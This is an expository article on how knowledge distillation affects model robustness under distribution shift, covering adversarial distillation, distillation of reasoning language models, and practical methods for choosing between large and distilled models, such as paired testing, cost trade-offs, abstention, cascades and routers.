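In an ICML paper, Lee and Chung trace the problem to training images that a student can't learn to classify robustly. For each network design, they trained 60 models with six methods and looked for training images that all 60 got wrong. They found 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a much larger network. Since the number falls so much with size, most of these images require features that a small network can't represent under adversarial training, rather than being mislabeled or damaged.

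A simplified model with two classes shows why a confident teacher does damage on such images. Let a be the teacher's score for the true label and z the student's, and let σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turn a score into a probability. The loss is

σ(a) · log(1 + e^(−z)) + σ(−a) · log(1 + e^z)

and its slope with respect to z is σ(z) − σ(a). Training therefore pushes the student's score up whenever the teacher is more confident than the student. A student that sees nothing useful in an image has z = 0, or a probability of 50%. If the teacher is unsure too, with a = 0, the slope is zero and the student can leave the image alone. If the teacher is 99% sure, the student is under steady pressure to become sure as well. It can do so only by memorizing random details of that one image, and these memorized details eventually drown out the robust features it has learned.

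The "bad" teacher in this account is at least as good as the good one, and may be more robust, because it can use a feature that the student can't. Lee and Chung prove the result for a two-layer network designed to be unable to use one feature, which is a strong simplification. They also report that in real image classifiers, a teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images predicts its student's robustness well.

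### Why this may not carry over to natural shifts

Something similar might happen under ordinary distribution shift. In ShiftKD, a stronger teacher produced a worse student on PACS, and the largest DistillPath teacher produced the least accurate kaiko student. But neither study checked whether the teachers were confident on images that the students could not learn. The DistillPath students were also trained to copy features, so they received no confident labels.

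There are two reasons to expect a difference. First, an image counts as unlearnable here if a model can't classify it correctly under the worst small change, which is much harder than classifying the unchanged image. So a small network may have thousands of unlearnable images under adversarial training and far fewer in ordinary training. Second, memorizing is easier when a model sees the same images many times. MobileCLIP2 trained on 13 billion samples drawn from about 2 billion images, so it saw each image only six or seven times on average, with varying captions and alterations.

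Adversarially robust networks aren't reliably robust to distribution shift. The adversarially trained networks that Taori and colleagues tested on video frames had lower OOD accuracy than normally trained networks with the same architecture.

For language models, the opposite adjustment has even helped. Lee and Chung's theory favors a teacher that is unsure about the examples a student finds hardest, while Du and colleagues raised HANS scores with a method that kept the teacher fully confident on hard examples. These results don't contradict each other, because Du and colleagues' hard examples were not necessarily unlearnable. But advice for resisting attacks may not help a developer worried about new hospitals or misleading backgrounds.

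## Reasoning models trained on a stronger model's outputs

Large language models are now usually distilled by training the student on text that the teacher has written, rather than by matching the teacher's probabilities or internal features as in the methods described so far. Developers have used this approach to make small reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer and do well on standard tests. The evidence on how well these models handle unfamiliar problems is mixed, but training on a narrow range of problems seems to do more harm than learning from a teacher.

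### Learning from written solutions

The best-known example comes from the *DeepSeek-R1* report (2025). DeepSeek generated 800,000 samples with its R1 model and used them to fine-tune open Qwen and Llama models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters.

For a problem x and a teacher-written solution with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the student minimizes

loss = −Σₜ log p_S(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p_S is the student's probability for a token. This is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, with the teacher's text in the role of the label. Unlike in Hinton and colleagues' method, the student sees only the token that the teacher happened to write. If the teacher was 70% likely to try algebra next and 30% likely to draw a diagram, one solution contains only one of these, though the proportions come through over many solutions. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*,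 explain that many developers settle for text because having the teacher supervise every token of a long solution can be expensive.

### A student has to continue from its own text

Training on written solutions creates a mismatch between training and use, which researchers call exposure bias:

1. In training, the student predicts each token after reading the problem and the teacher's text up to that point. If it predicts wrongly, its next prediction still starts from the teacher's text.
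2. In use, the student has only its own text to continue from.
3. At some point it writes something the teacher would not have written, such as a wrong sign in an equation.
4. It now has to continue from a kind of text it never saw in training, so it is more likely to make another error, which takes it further from familiar text.

Long solutions give the student more chances to make mistakes. On a set of math contests from 2024, R1 averaged 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem. A student that made one mistake every 1,000 tokens would make about nine in a solution of that length. The mismatch exists even on familiar problems and is probably worse on unfamiliar ones, where mistakes are more common.

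Solutions written by reasoning models contain false starts and corrections, so a student trained on them sees some examples of recovering from an error. But these are the teacher's errors, and a weaker student will also make others.

### On standard tests, distillation beat reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning (RL) for over 10,000 steps to test whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. In this kind of training, the model attempts problems, a program checks its answers, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind of text that led to correct answers.

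The table compares this model with R1 and with a distilled model of the same size. AIME is a hard American high school math contest, GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. The last column uses the same formula as for ShiftKD, with the RL model as the baseline.

| Test | R1 (teacher) | 32B, RL without a teacher | 32B, distilled | Share recovered |
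| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 79.8 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 78% |
| MATH-500 | 97.3 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 47% |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5 | 55.0 | 62.1 | 43% |
| LiveCodeBench | 65.9 | 40.2 | 57.2 | 66% |

Distillation scored higher than RL on all four tests. RL still contributed to that result, since R1, the teacher, learned to reason through RL. The tests are also standard ones in math, code and science, the subjects of the RL training, so they provide little evidence about robustness to distribution shift.

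*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) gives some evidence on how distillation on math affects performance in science. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on only 920 of R1's solutions to past math contest problems scored 60.0% on GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, up from 34.9% before this training. Three RL-trained models of the same size scored between 48.4% and 57.7%, despite training on 8,000 to 57,000 problems.

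### When the rules changed, imitation failed

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, reached a much less favorable conclusion about imitation. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is fine-tuning on written solutions.) They used two tasks whose rules they could change:

- In a card game, the model must combine the numbers on four cards to make 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the OOD test they count as 11, 12 and 13.
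- In a navigation task, the model follows directions through city streets. In training it answers with compass directions such as "north". In the OOD test it must answer with "left", "right" and so on.

The prompt always states the current rule. The researchers first fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on solutions, then trained it further with either more fine-tuning or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The table gives success rates under the changed rule, as a percentage of games for the card task and of steps for navigation.

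| Task | Starting point | More imitation | RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, as pictures | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, with pictures | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

Changes in appearance had a similar effect. Training on routes in New York raised the RL model's success rate in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, but lowered the imitating model's to 11.1%.

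The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% is too large to dismiss, but RL's advantage depended partly on the setup. The RL model could revise its answer several times after feedback from a checking program. Its OOD score on the text version of the card game rose by 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 with one. RL also failed without some initial imitation training, because the original model's rambling answers contained nothing to reward.

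### Much of the failure came from the training recipe

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They suspected that because the rule never changed in training, the model had learned to ignore the sentence that stated it. They tested this by telling the model to move with the numbers 1 to 4 while the program accepted only the old commands, "up", "down", "left" and "right". The model did about as well as on the ordinary puzzle, so it was ignoring the instruction and relying on the fixed rule from training.

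Varying the rule during training made models do much better under rules they had never seen, while accuracy on the original task stayed high. One variation replaced the four Sokoban commands with random words and explained them in the prompt. For harder puzzles, such as those with larger grids or five cards, models also needed training solutions that included worked reasoning. With both changes, imitation matched or beat RL. But like the paraphrases that raised HANS scores, varying the rule only helps with a shortcut that developers already know about.

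Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that Chu and colleagues trained on solutions without long reasoning, and that other studies stopped training too early. Ren's team fine-tuned pretrained models on about 20,000 math solutions written by Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, the 14-billion-parameter model was much better at math, only slightly better at code and science, and worse at following instructions. Over eight passes, scores outside math often dipped and then rose above their starting level.

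| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B, pretrained only | 14.7 | 44.1 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-14B, after eight passes | 66.0 | 63.3 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, pretrained only | 12.0 | 39.7 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, after eight passes | 47.7 | 48.5 | 31.0 |

After training only on math solutions, the larger student gained 17.6 points on code, while the smaller one gained only 1.9. Training on lower-quality math solutions cut the larger model's code score to 20.4%, whereas training on long reasoning about a simple number game raised it to 43.8%. Models trained on long reasoning also became more likely to comply with harmful requests.

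*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) similarly filters the training data for vision-language models to narrow the difference between imitation and RL.

Ren and colleagues' students started as pretrained models with no further training, so they had a lot to gain in every subject. The results show that skills learned from math solutions can carry over to other subjects, but not whether a finished reasoning model would lose some of its existing abilities after distillation on a narrow set of solutions.

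### Expert solutions raised training scores and lowered test scores

To study learning from human experts, Mendes and colleagues collected 417 old AIME problems that the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed to solve in 32 attempts, along with human-written solutions. Models that simply imitated the solutions did best on the training problems but worse than the original model on new ones.

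The researchers blame the way experts write. A line such as "solving the quadratic, we obtain" is enough for a human reader but skips steps that the model needs to write out. A model that imitates such lines learns to jump to a result without working it out. Their remedy has two steps:

1. The model reads the expert solution and writes a fuller one in its own words, about four times as long on average. For reasoning models, a copy without access to the solution proposes each token, and the copy with access replaces any token to which it gives a probability below 80%.
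2. The model then trains on the fuller solutions without seeing the expert's. Because the copy that wrote them knew the answer, it may have forced a step to reach a known result. The loss therefore also pushes the student away from a third copy, which sees only the final answer and a list of intermediate results and so tends to jump between them.

At each token, the loss is

KL(student ‖ copy with the full solution) − γ · KL(student ‖ copy with only the results)

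with γ set to 0.1. The table shows the share of new problems that the model solved in one attempt, and the share that it solved at least once in 128 attempts.

| Test | One attempt, before → after | 128 attempts, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 9.8% → 8.8% | 51.7% → 63.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 4.1% → 4.3% | 41.0% → 46.0% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 6.8% → 6.4% | 33.5% → 37.8% |

The gains appear only with many attempts, so they are useful when a program can pick out the correct answer but much less useful to someone who asks once. The second term in the loss seems to contribute little. Without it, the model solved 44 of BeyondAIME's 100 problems in 128 attempts, two fewer than with it.

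Plain imitation may not fail when the solutions come from a strong model. Such a model writes out its steps and isn't given the answer in advance, so its solutions should have fewer gaps of either kind. Mendes and colleagues also trained a student on solutions from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. With up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning and 128 attempts, the student solved 55% of problems, compared with 49% for their own method.

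### On-policy distillation trains the student on its own attempts

On-policy distillation deals with exposure bias directly. The student writes a solution, and at each token the teacher reads the student's text so far and computes its own probabilities for what should come next. The student then minimizes

loss = Σₜ KL(p_S(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ p_T(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

where p_T is the teacher's probability and the y's are now the student's own tokens. In practice, developers often score only the token that the student wrote, by log(p_T / p_S). If the student gave that token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 5%, the score is −2.3 and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 80%, the score is +0.5 and training makes it more likely.

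The student is therefore trained to continue from its own mistakes. This removes the mismatch on the training problems, but a new kind of problem can still lead the student to write text unlike any it was trained on.

Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, trained students on English math problems and tested them on Chinese math problems, on chains of problems in which each answer feeds into the next, and on code and science. Students improved on all of these when the teacher was built from the same base model as the student, and often came close to the teacher's level. Teachers built from a different base model helped mainly on the kind of problem used in training. For example, Polaris-7B shared the 7-billion-parameter student's base model and Light-R1-14B did not. Light-R1-14B was the better model, but it produced a much weaker student, which barely improved on chained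 problems.

This is less encouraging for anyone who wants a smaller model. The best results came when the teacher and student were built from the same base model, and such pairs are normally the same size. Distilling a large model into a small one usually involves different base models, which brought narrower benefits.

Broad transfer can also pass on the teacher's weaknesses. One teacher was good at math but worse at science than its student, and training on math problems alone lowered the student's science score.

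*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) tested a variant in which the teacher is the same model with extra information. On unfamiliar search tasks, the on-policy version beat both the original model and ordinary RL, but only for more capable models. Smaller models may have overfitted to the teacher.

### Narrow training did more harm than having a teacher

Few of these studies report exact scores under shift for a teacher, its student and a same-size baseline. The most useful comparison is by Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*. They trained Qwen3-8B, already a finished reasoning model, on each of three sets of math problems, the easiest at grade-school level. The three training methods were RL without a teacher, on-policy distillation from the resulting RL models, and on-policy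 distillation from the larger Qwen3-32B.

The students of Qwen3-32B averaged 99.3% of their teacher's score on two easier tests, which the paper treats as in-distribution. The table shows their results on three harder contests, which the paper treats as out-of-distribution.

| How Qwen3-8B was trained | Average change on the harder tests |
| --- | --- |
| RL, no teacher | −11.4 points |
| Distillation from the RL-trained 8B models | −8.6 points |
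| Distillation from Qwen3-32B | −3.0 points |

A student distilled from the 32-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on hard problems than it would have without this training. The performance of a same-sized model trained on the same problems without a teacher dropped almost four times as much. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from training on a narrow set of problems, and a strong teacher reduced it. RL, which had generalized well in Chu and colleagues' tasks, did worst here.

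The three-point loss is uncertain. Two of the three harder tests are AIME contests with 30 problems each, and Wang and colleagues did not check how much results vary between training runs. They also counted a test as OOD if at least one of the RL-trained models fell to 97% or less of the original model's score, so a loss for RL on these tests is partly built into the definition. All three rows use the same scores for the original model, so if those were high by luck, every method would appear to do harm. Lin and colleagues also note that Qwen3-8B's makers had already distilled it from stronger models, so it is not an undistilled baseline.

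Li and colleagues had found that even grade-school problems gave students most of the benefit of a more varied set of math problems. The two results can both be right, because Li and colleagues' students started weaker and had less accuracy to lose. *DeepSeek-R1* reports a score of 28.9% on AIME 2024 for their smallest student, whereas Qwen3-8B scored about 66% on the 2025 contest before Wang and colleagues trained it.

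The loss disappeared when Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the grade-school problems with problems from OpenR1, a more varied collection. The student trained on Qwen3-32B's outputs then beat the original model on all five tests. For the AIME, however, this comparison counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts is right, while the earlier one averaged over the eight attempts. The new problems may also have brought the training data closer to the contest problems.

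Another remedy was to mix in coding questions and train the student to match the original Qwen3-8B on them. For a student of an RL-trained model, this raised the AIME 2025 score from 60.8% to 67.5%, slightly above the original model's, and lowered the grade-school math score by only 0.2 points.

Wang and colleagues also tested tasks that combine two separately taught skills. After distillation on code and on long documents, a student improved at both, but its score on questions about large bodies of code stayed at 44%, while its two teachers scored 50% and 58%. On SWE-bench Verified, which requires fixing real software, a student trained on coding and tool use rose from 6.6% to 8.1%, while its teacher scored 9.8%.

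## Choosing a model for data that will shift

Neither a model's size nor its training method reliably predicts its accuracy on shifted data. Anyone choosing between a large model and a distilled one therefore has to test both on data that resemble the new setting. The evidence supports the following procedure:

1. Name the likely shift, because a model that copes with one shift may fail under another. Common candidates are a new hospital, camera, region, period or group of users. If the training data contain a known shortcut, ask whether its link to the label could change.
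2. Label a test set from another site, period or user group, because accuracy on familiar data may not reveal which model will do best elsewhere.
3. Compare the large model, its distilled student and a same-size baseline, because only the baseline shows whether distillation helped.
4. Test each model in its final form, because fine-tuning can remove robustness that the pretrained model had.
5. Rank the models by OOD accuracy and worst-group accuracy, because these measure how often users will get a right answer.
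6. Use the gap to diagnose problems and not to choose, because a weak model can have a small gap.

Choosing a model with an existing validation set instead of labeling new data is risky. In *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025) trained models on WILDS, a collection of datasets with real-world distribution shifts. On four of its classification tasks, the model chosen using the provided validation set was more than a percentage point less accurate than the best one available.

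The model with the highest OOD accuracy may not have the highest worst-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy deserves more weight if nobody knows how common each group will be in the new setting. As long as accuracy within each group stays the same, overall accuracy can't fall below worst-group accuracy, whatever the mix of groups.

Once the models are ranked, the gap can help explain a drop in performance. Suppose a model does worse on scans from a new hospital. If a model trained on that hospital's scans does no better on them, the scans are probably harder, as the Daily Mail questions were. If it does much better, the shift is the likelier cause, and training data from more hospitals should help.

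### How many test items the comparison needs

In an invented example, a large model has an OOD accuracy of 84% and its distilled student 81%. If each model answers its own 500 independent items, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.84 · 0.16/500 + 0.81 · 0.19/500) ≈ 0.024

or 2.4 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from −1.7 to +7.7 points, so the test cannot separate the two models. It doesn't show that they are equally good either, since the student could be almost eight points worse. With 2,500 items per model, the standard error is about 1.1 points and the interval runs from 0.9 to 5.1.

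Testing both models on the same items usually takes fewer, because models tend to fail on the same ones. If b is the share of items that only the large model gets right, and c the share that only the student gets right, the standard error is

√((b + c − (b − c)²)/n)

When both models are tested on the same items, the standard error of the difference in accuracy depends mostly on the items that only one model gets right. Suppose one model alone is right on 8% of items and the other alone is right on 5%. With 500 shared items, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, and about 1,100 shared items give the same precision as 2,500 separate items per model.

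*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparison of language models for this reason. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured the benefit on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many tests, the standard error of a paired difference was about the same as that of one model's score, so a paired comparison needs roughly half as many items as an unpaired one. Pairing doesn't reduce the number if the two models' errors are unrelated, but that is unlikely for a student and its teacher.

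Language models add another source of noise because they can answer the same question differently each time. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points for an unpaired test to distinguish them, or by 8 points for a paired test. Averaging over repeated answers in the paired test lowers this to between 2 and 4 points.

Related test items carry less information than independent ones. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Several scans from one patient raise the same problem. Thousands of scans from one new hospital are still a sample of one hospital, so a model meant for many hospitals needs to be tested on several.

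Measuring worst-group accuracy reliably requires enough test items in every group. If a test set of 500 contains 25 items from a rare group, an accuracy of 80% on that group has a standard error of 8 percentage points. Collecting extra items from rare groups reduces this error, but the overall average should then weight each group by its expected share.

When labels are expensive, a program can choose which items people should label. Kay and colleagues' method, CODA, works as follows:

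1. It combines the candidate models' predictions into a provisional label for each item.
2. It uses these labels to estimate which mistakes each model tends to make, and how likely each model is to be the best.
3. It asks a person to label the item that should reduce the uncertainty about the best model the most.
4. It updates its estimates and repeats the last two steps.

CODA was tested on 26 tasks, each with between 9 and 240 candidate models. More than half the time, it found a model within one point of the best using fewer than 25 labels. It failed badly on two tasks with unbalanced classes. On one of them, CoLA, it came to favor a model that gave every item the same label. CODA is also designed to select for average accuracy, so it is poorly suited to choosing a model by worst-group accuracy.

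### Weighing accuracy against cost

A three-point difference in accuracy means three more errors per 100 inputs. Whether that matters depends on what an error costs. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put everything in dollars:

cost per input = running cost + cost of delay + (cost of an error × error rate)

Suppose the large model in the example costs 1 cent per input and the student 0.1 cents, with no difference in speed. The large model then costs an extra 0.9 cents per input and prevents 0.03 errors, so it is worth using if an error costs more than 0.9/0.03, or 30 cents. Given the interval of 0.9 to 5.1 points for the difference in accuracy, the break-even cost could be anywhere from about 18 cents to a dollar.

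For many uses the answer is clear despite this uncertainty. Zellinger and Thomson estimate from the size and frequency of malpractice payouts that an error in medical diagnosis costs about $333. That is about a thousand times the break-even cost in the example, and it is probably far too low because it leaves out the harm to patients who never sue. A wrong product suggestion in an online shop might cost less than a cent, which is well below the break-even cost.

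Some errors can do far more harm than others. A missed bleed in a head scan is much worse than a false alarm, so a hospital should count the two separately and weight each by the harm it causes.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Unlabeled data from the new setting are often plentiful, and researchers have tried to use them to estimate a model's accuracy there. One method, average thresholded confidence, uses the model's confidence in its predictions. If a model is 90% accurate on familiar data, the method finds the confidence threshold that 90% of familiar items exceed. If 78% of the new items exceed that threshold, the estimated accuracy on the new data is 78%.

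Other methods use agreement between models. When models' OOD accuracy is linearly related to their in-distribution accuracy, the rate at which pairs of models agree often follows nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so researchers can fit that line on unlabeled data and use it to predict OOD accuracy.

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. They measured the rank correlation between predicted scores and the models' true accuracies, and called a method effective on a dataset if the correlation exceeded 0.7. The table shows some of the results.

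| Dataset | Shift | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Effective methods (of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial damage to pictures | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New data collection | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| FMoW | Later years, other regions | 0.96 | 0.86 | 4 |
| iWildCam | New camera locations | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | New hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA | Worst group (blond men) | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
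| CheXpert | Worst group (ill women) | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

The methods work well on artificially corrupted data, which most earlier studies tested them on. They mostly fail on the groups where models perform worst, and on Camelyon17 the agreement method tends to rank worse models higher.

Shortcuts are a likely reason for the failures on worst groups. A model that associates blond hair with women can be confidently wrong about blond men, so high confidence no longer indicates a right answer. To check this, Yu and colleagues also tested five of the methods separately on each class of PACS, where the groups don't depend on a strong shortcut. The average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79, so small groups alone don't seem to be the problem.

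A method with a high rank correlation may still fail to separate a model with 84% accuracy from one with 81%, because the model pools in *ODP-Bench* mix many designs, and ranking is easy when accuracies differ widely. *ODP-Bench* also suggests that accuracy is harder to estimate for larger models. When the researchers moved from ResNet-50 to a larger vision transformer on PACS, most methods did worse, although the confidence threshold method did not.

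Agreement is especially misleading between a student and its teacher, because distillation trains the student to repeat the teacher's mistakes too. Even unrelated models can share a bias. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested four models on eye charts and found a correlation of 0.998 between agreement with the majority answer and accuracy. But the models also tended to answer "right", and this bias explained their agreement on a chart where every symbol pointed right.

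A more general model may help estimate another model's performance under shift. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) uses one for guidance, arguing that estimates based only on the evaluated model become unreliable under shift because its predictions are biased. Another option for language models is to check whether a model's repeated answers agree. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that such agreement tracked correctness across 36 combinations of model and dataset, although a model that makes the same mistake every time would still look reliable by this measure.

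Using labels from other datasets may give worse results than using no labels. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared detectors for false agreement, where the answers match but are wrong. In one of two setups, a detector trained on other datasets had an AUROC of 0.64, while a simple confidence score that needed no labels had 0.71. A detector trained with labels from the target data had 0.82.

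Label-free estimates of accuracy are most useful as a warning. A sharp fall in the estimate is a good reason to label some new data, but a steady estimate is weak evidence that the model is still accurate, especially where a shortcut it learned may no longer work.

### Abstaining when the model is unsure

A model can abstain when its confidence is low and leave the input to a person. If a person's time costs $2 per case and an error costs $50, abstaining saves money on average when the chance of an error is above 4%, assuming the person gets the case right.

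Letting a model decline to answer when it is unsure works well on familiar data. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a ResNet-18 that got 7.1% of CIFAR-10's test pictures wrong. When the model skipped pictures for which its probabilities were spread out beyond a threshold, it answered 85% of the test set and got only 2.1% of those answers wrong. Gogulapati set the threshold using 1,000 labeled pictures, with a statistical guarantee that the error rate would stay below 5%. The guarantee assumes that future pictures come from the same source, so it doesn't cover shifted data. The study also covers only one dataset and one training run.

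Abstaining becomes less effective under shift. An 81% accurate model that abstained on exactly the inputs it would get wrong could answer the other 81% without error. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measured how far real models fall short of this ideal. The shortfall grew as pictures became more damaged, and also grew on tissue slides from a new hospital.

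Rescaling a model's confidence scores can make them more accurate on average, but it does little to improve which inputs the model abstains on. The model abstains on the inputs with the lowest confidence, and rescaling barely changes which inputs those are. On ordinary data, averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks improved the ranking of inputs by confidence the most.

### Passing hard inputs to the larger model

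In a cascade, the small model answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the input to the large model. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) notes that this rule has no guarantee of reliability.

A cascade can be more accurate than either of its models. Suppose the 81% accurate student passes 30 of every 100 inputs to the large model, and these include 15 of the student's 19 mistakes. The student makes 4 mistakes on the 70 inputs it keeps. If the large model gets 10 of the other 30 wrong, the cascade makes 14 mistakes and is 86% accurate, compared with 84% for the large model alone.

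If a shift makes the student's confidence unrelated to its accuracy, the 30 inputs it passes to the large model are effectively random. The student makes about 13.3 errors on the 70 it keeps, and the large model makes 4.8 on the other 30. Their combined accuracy falls to 82%, even though neither model has become less accurate.

In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) compared a small network, a large one and a cascade of the two. On clean CIFAR-10 pictures, the small network scored 75.2%, the large one 94.1% and the cascade 92.2%. They estimate that the cascade used about 60% of the large model's energy. That estimate is doubtful because it is no higher than the figure for the small network alone, even though the cascade also ran the large one on about half the pictures.

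With mild noise, the large network was still much more accurate than the small one (84% against 67%), but the small network's confidence no longer identified which pictures to pass to the large one. Mitra and colleagues estimate that better routing could have recovered about 19 points of accuracy. On CIFAR-100, severe noise left both networks below 10% accuracy, so passing pictures on was useless. When CIFAR-10 pictures degraded gradually over a sequence of frames, the small network passed on 34–39% of them instead of 50.5%, and the cascade's answers became steadier but less accurate.

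Cascades of language models can also be a poor choice when the data doesn't shift. Zellinger and Thomson tested three on hard math problems, each with a Qwen3 model of 235 billion parameters as the "large" model. Using Qwen3 alone was usually better than using a cascade once an error cost more than 10 cents, if delay cost nothing. The exception, a cascade starting with Llama 3.1 405B, beat Qwen3 alone even when an error cost $10,000. Llama was less accurate than Qwen3 but unusually good at judging whether its own answers were correct. So the best first model in a cascade may not be the most accurate one, or even the one with fewer parameters. The test used only 250 problems and models from 2024 and 2025, and Llama also graded the answers.

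A router decides which model to use before any of them has answered, and this decision can also fail under shift. Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, tested routers on kinds of tasks missing from their training data. A common type of router finds similar past questions and picks the model that did best on them. On one benchmark, this router scored 0.6615 on a measure that combines accuracy and cost, almost the same as always using the best single model (0.6618). The questions it found were similar in topic or format but were a poor guide to which model would do well. Comparing questions by a language model's internal features raised the score to 0.7007.

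Other results depend on how large the shift is. In *LLM Router* (2026), routers trained on science and math questions scored 0.4 to 5.7 points lower on the humanities and social sciences than routers trained on all subjects. In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025), two existing routers averaged 44.6% and 52.5% on entirely new tasks, compared with 64.5% for the largest model alone. The paper's own router reached 66.1%.

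A cascade or router needs its own test on shifted data, because testing its component models separately will not reveal a failure in the rule that chooses between them.

### When public leaderboards mislead

A leaderboard is useful for making a shortlist, but its ranking may not hold for a particular use, most obviously because the data may be of a different kind. For example, ImageNet accuracy was only weakly related to vision-language models' scores on UrbanCars, a dataset in which the background and a nearby object are misleading cues. Leaderboards also usually test models before users fine-tune them.

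A model's score also depends on the mix of questions in the test. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) changed the mix in collections of English and Korean questions. A typical model's score varied by 3.4 points in English and 5.0 in Korean, enough to change which model scored highest in some comparisons. A company whose users ask mostly legal questions should give those questions more weight than a general leaderboard does.

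Scoring rules can also change how models rank. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compared two cybersecurity benchmarks that include the same two tasks, rating software vulnerabilities and identifying attackers, but extract and score answers differently. Their rankings of the same ten models agreed only weakly, with rank correlations of 0.29 and 0.24 (1 is perfect agreement).

A model's small lead over another may be due to chance. *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for comparing language models, warns that this is often true of a two-point difference on a few thousand items.

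### When a small distilled model is the better choice

The small model is the better choice if its savings outweigh its extra errors and the test rules out an unacceptable loss of accuracy, both overall and in the worst group. The team should set the largest acceptable loss before the test. In the example with 2,500 items per model, the student is between 0.9 and 5.1 points worse overall. A team could therefore choose it with a limit of six points, if the worst group also passes, but not with a limit of two.

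The large model sometimes cannot be used because a phone has no connection, a hospital does not let scans leave the building, or a machine needs an answer within milliseconds. The alternatives to the student are then the same-size baseline and no model at all.

A student that learned general features from varied data, as H0-mini did, is a safer choice than one trained to match a teacher's outputs on a single narrow dataset, because the latter may have learned a shortcut specific to that dataset.

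A student that does badly on only one group can still be useful if the system can recognize that group in advance. For example, if the student does badly on scans from one old machine, a fixed rule can send all of those scans to the large model, without relying on the student's confidence.
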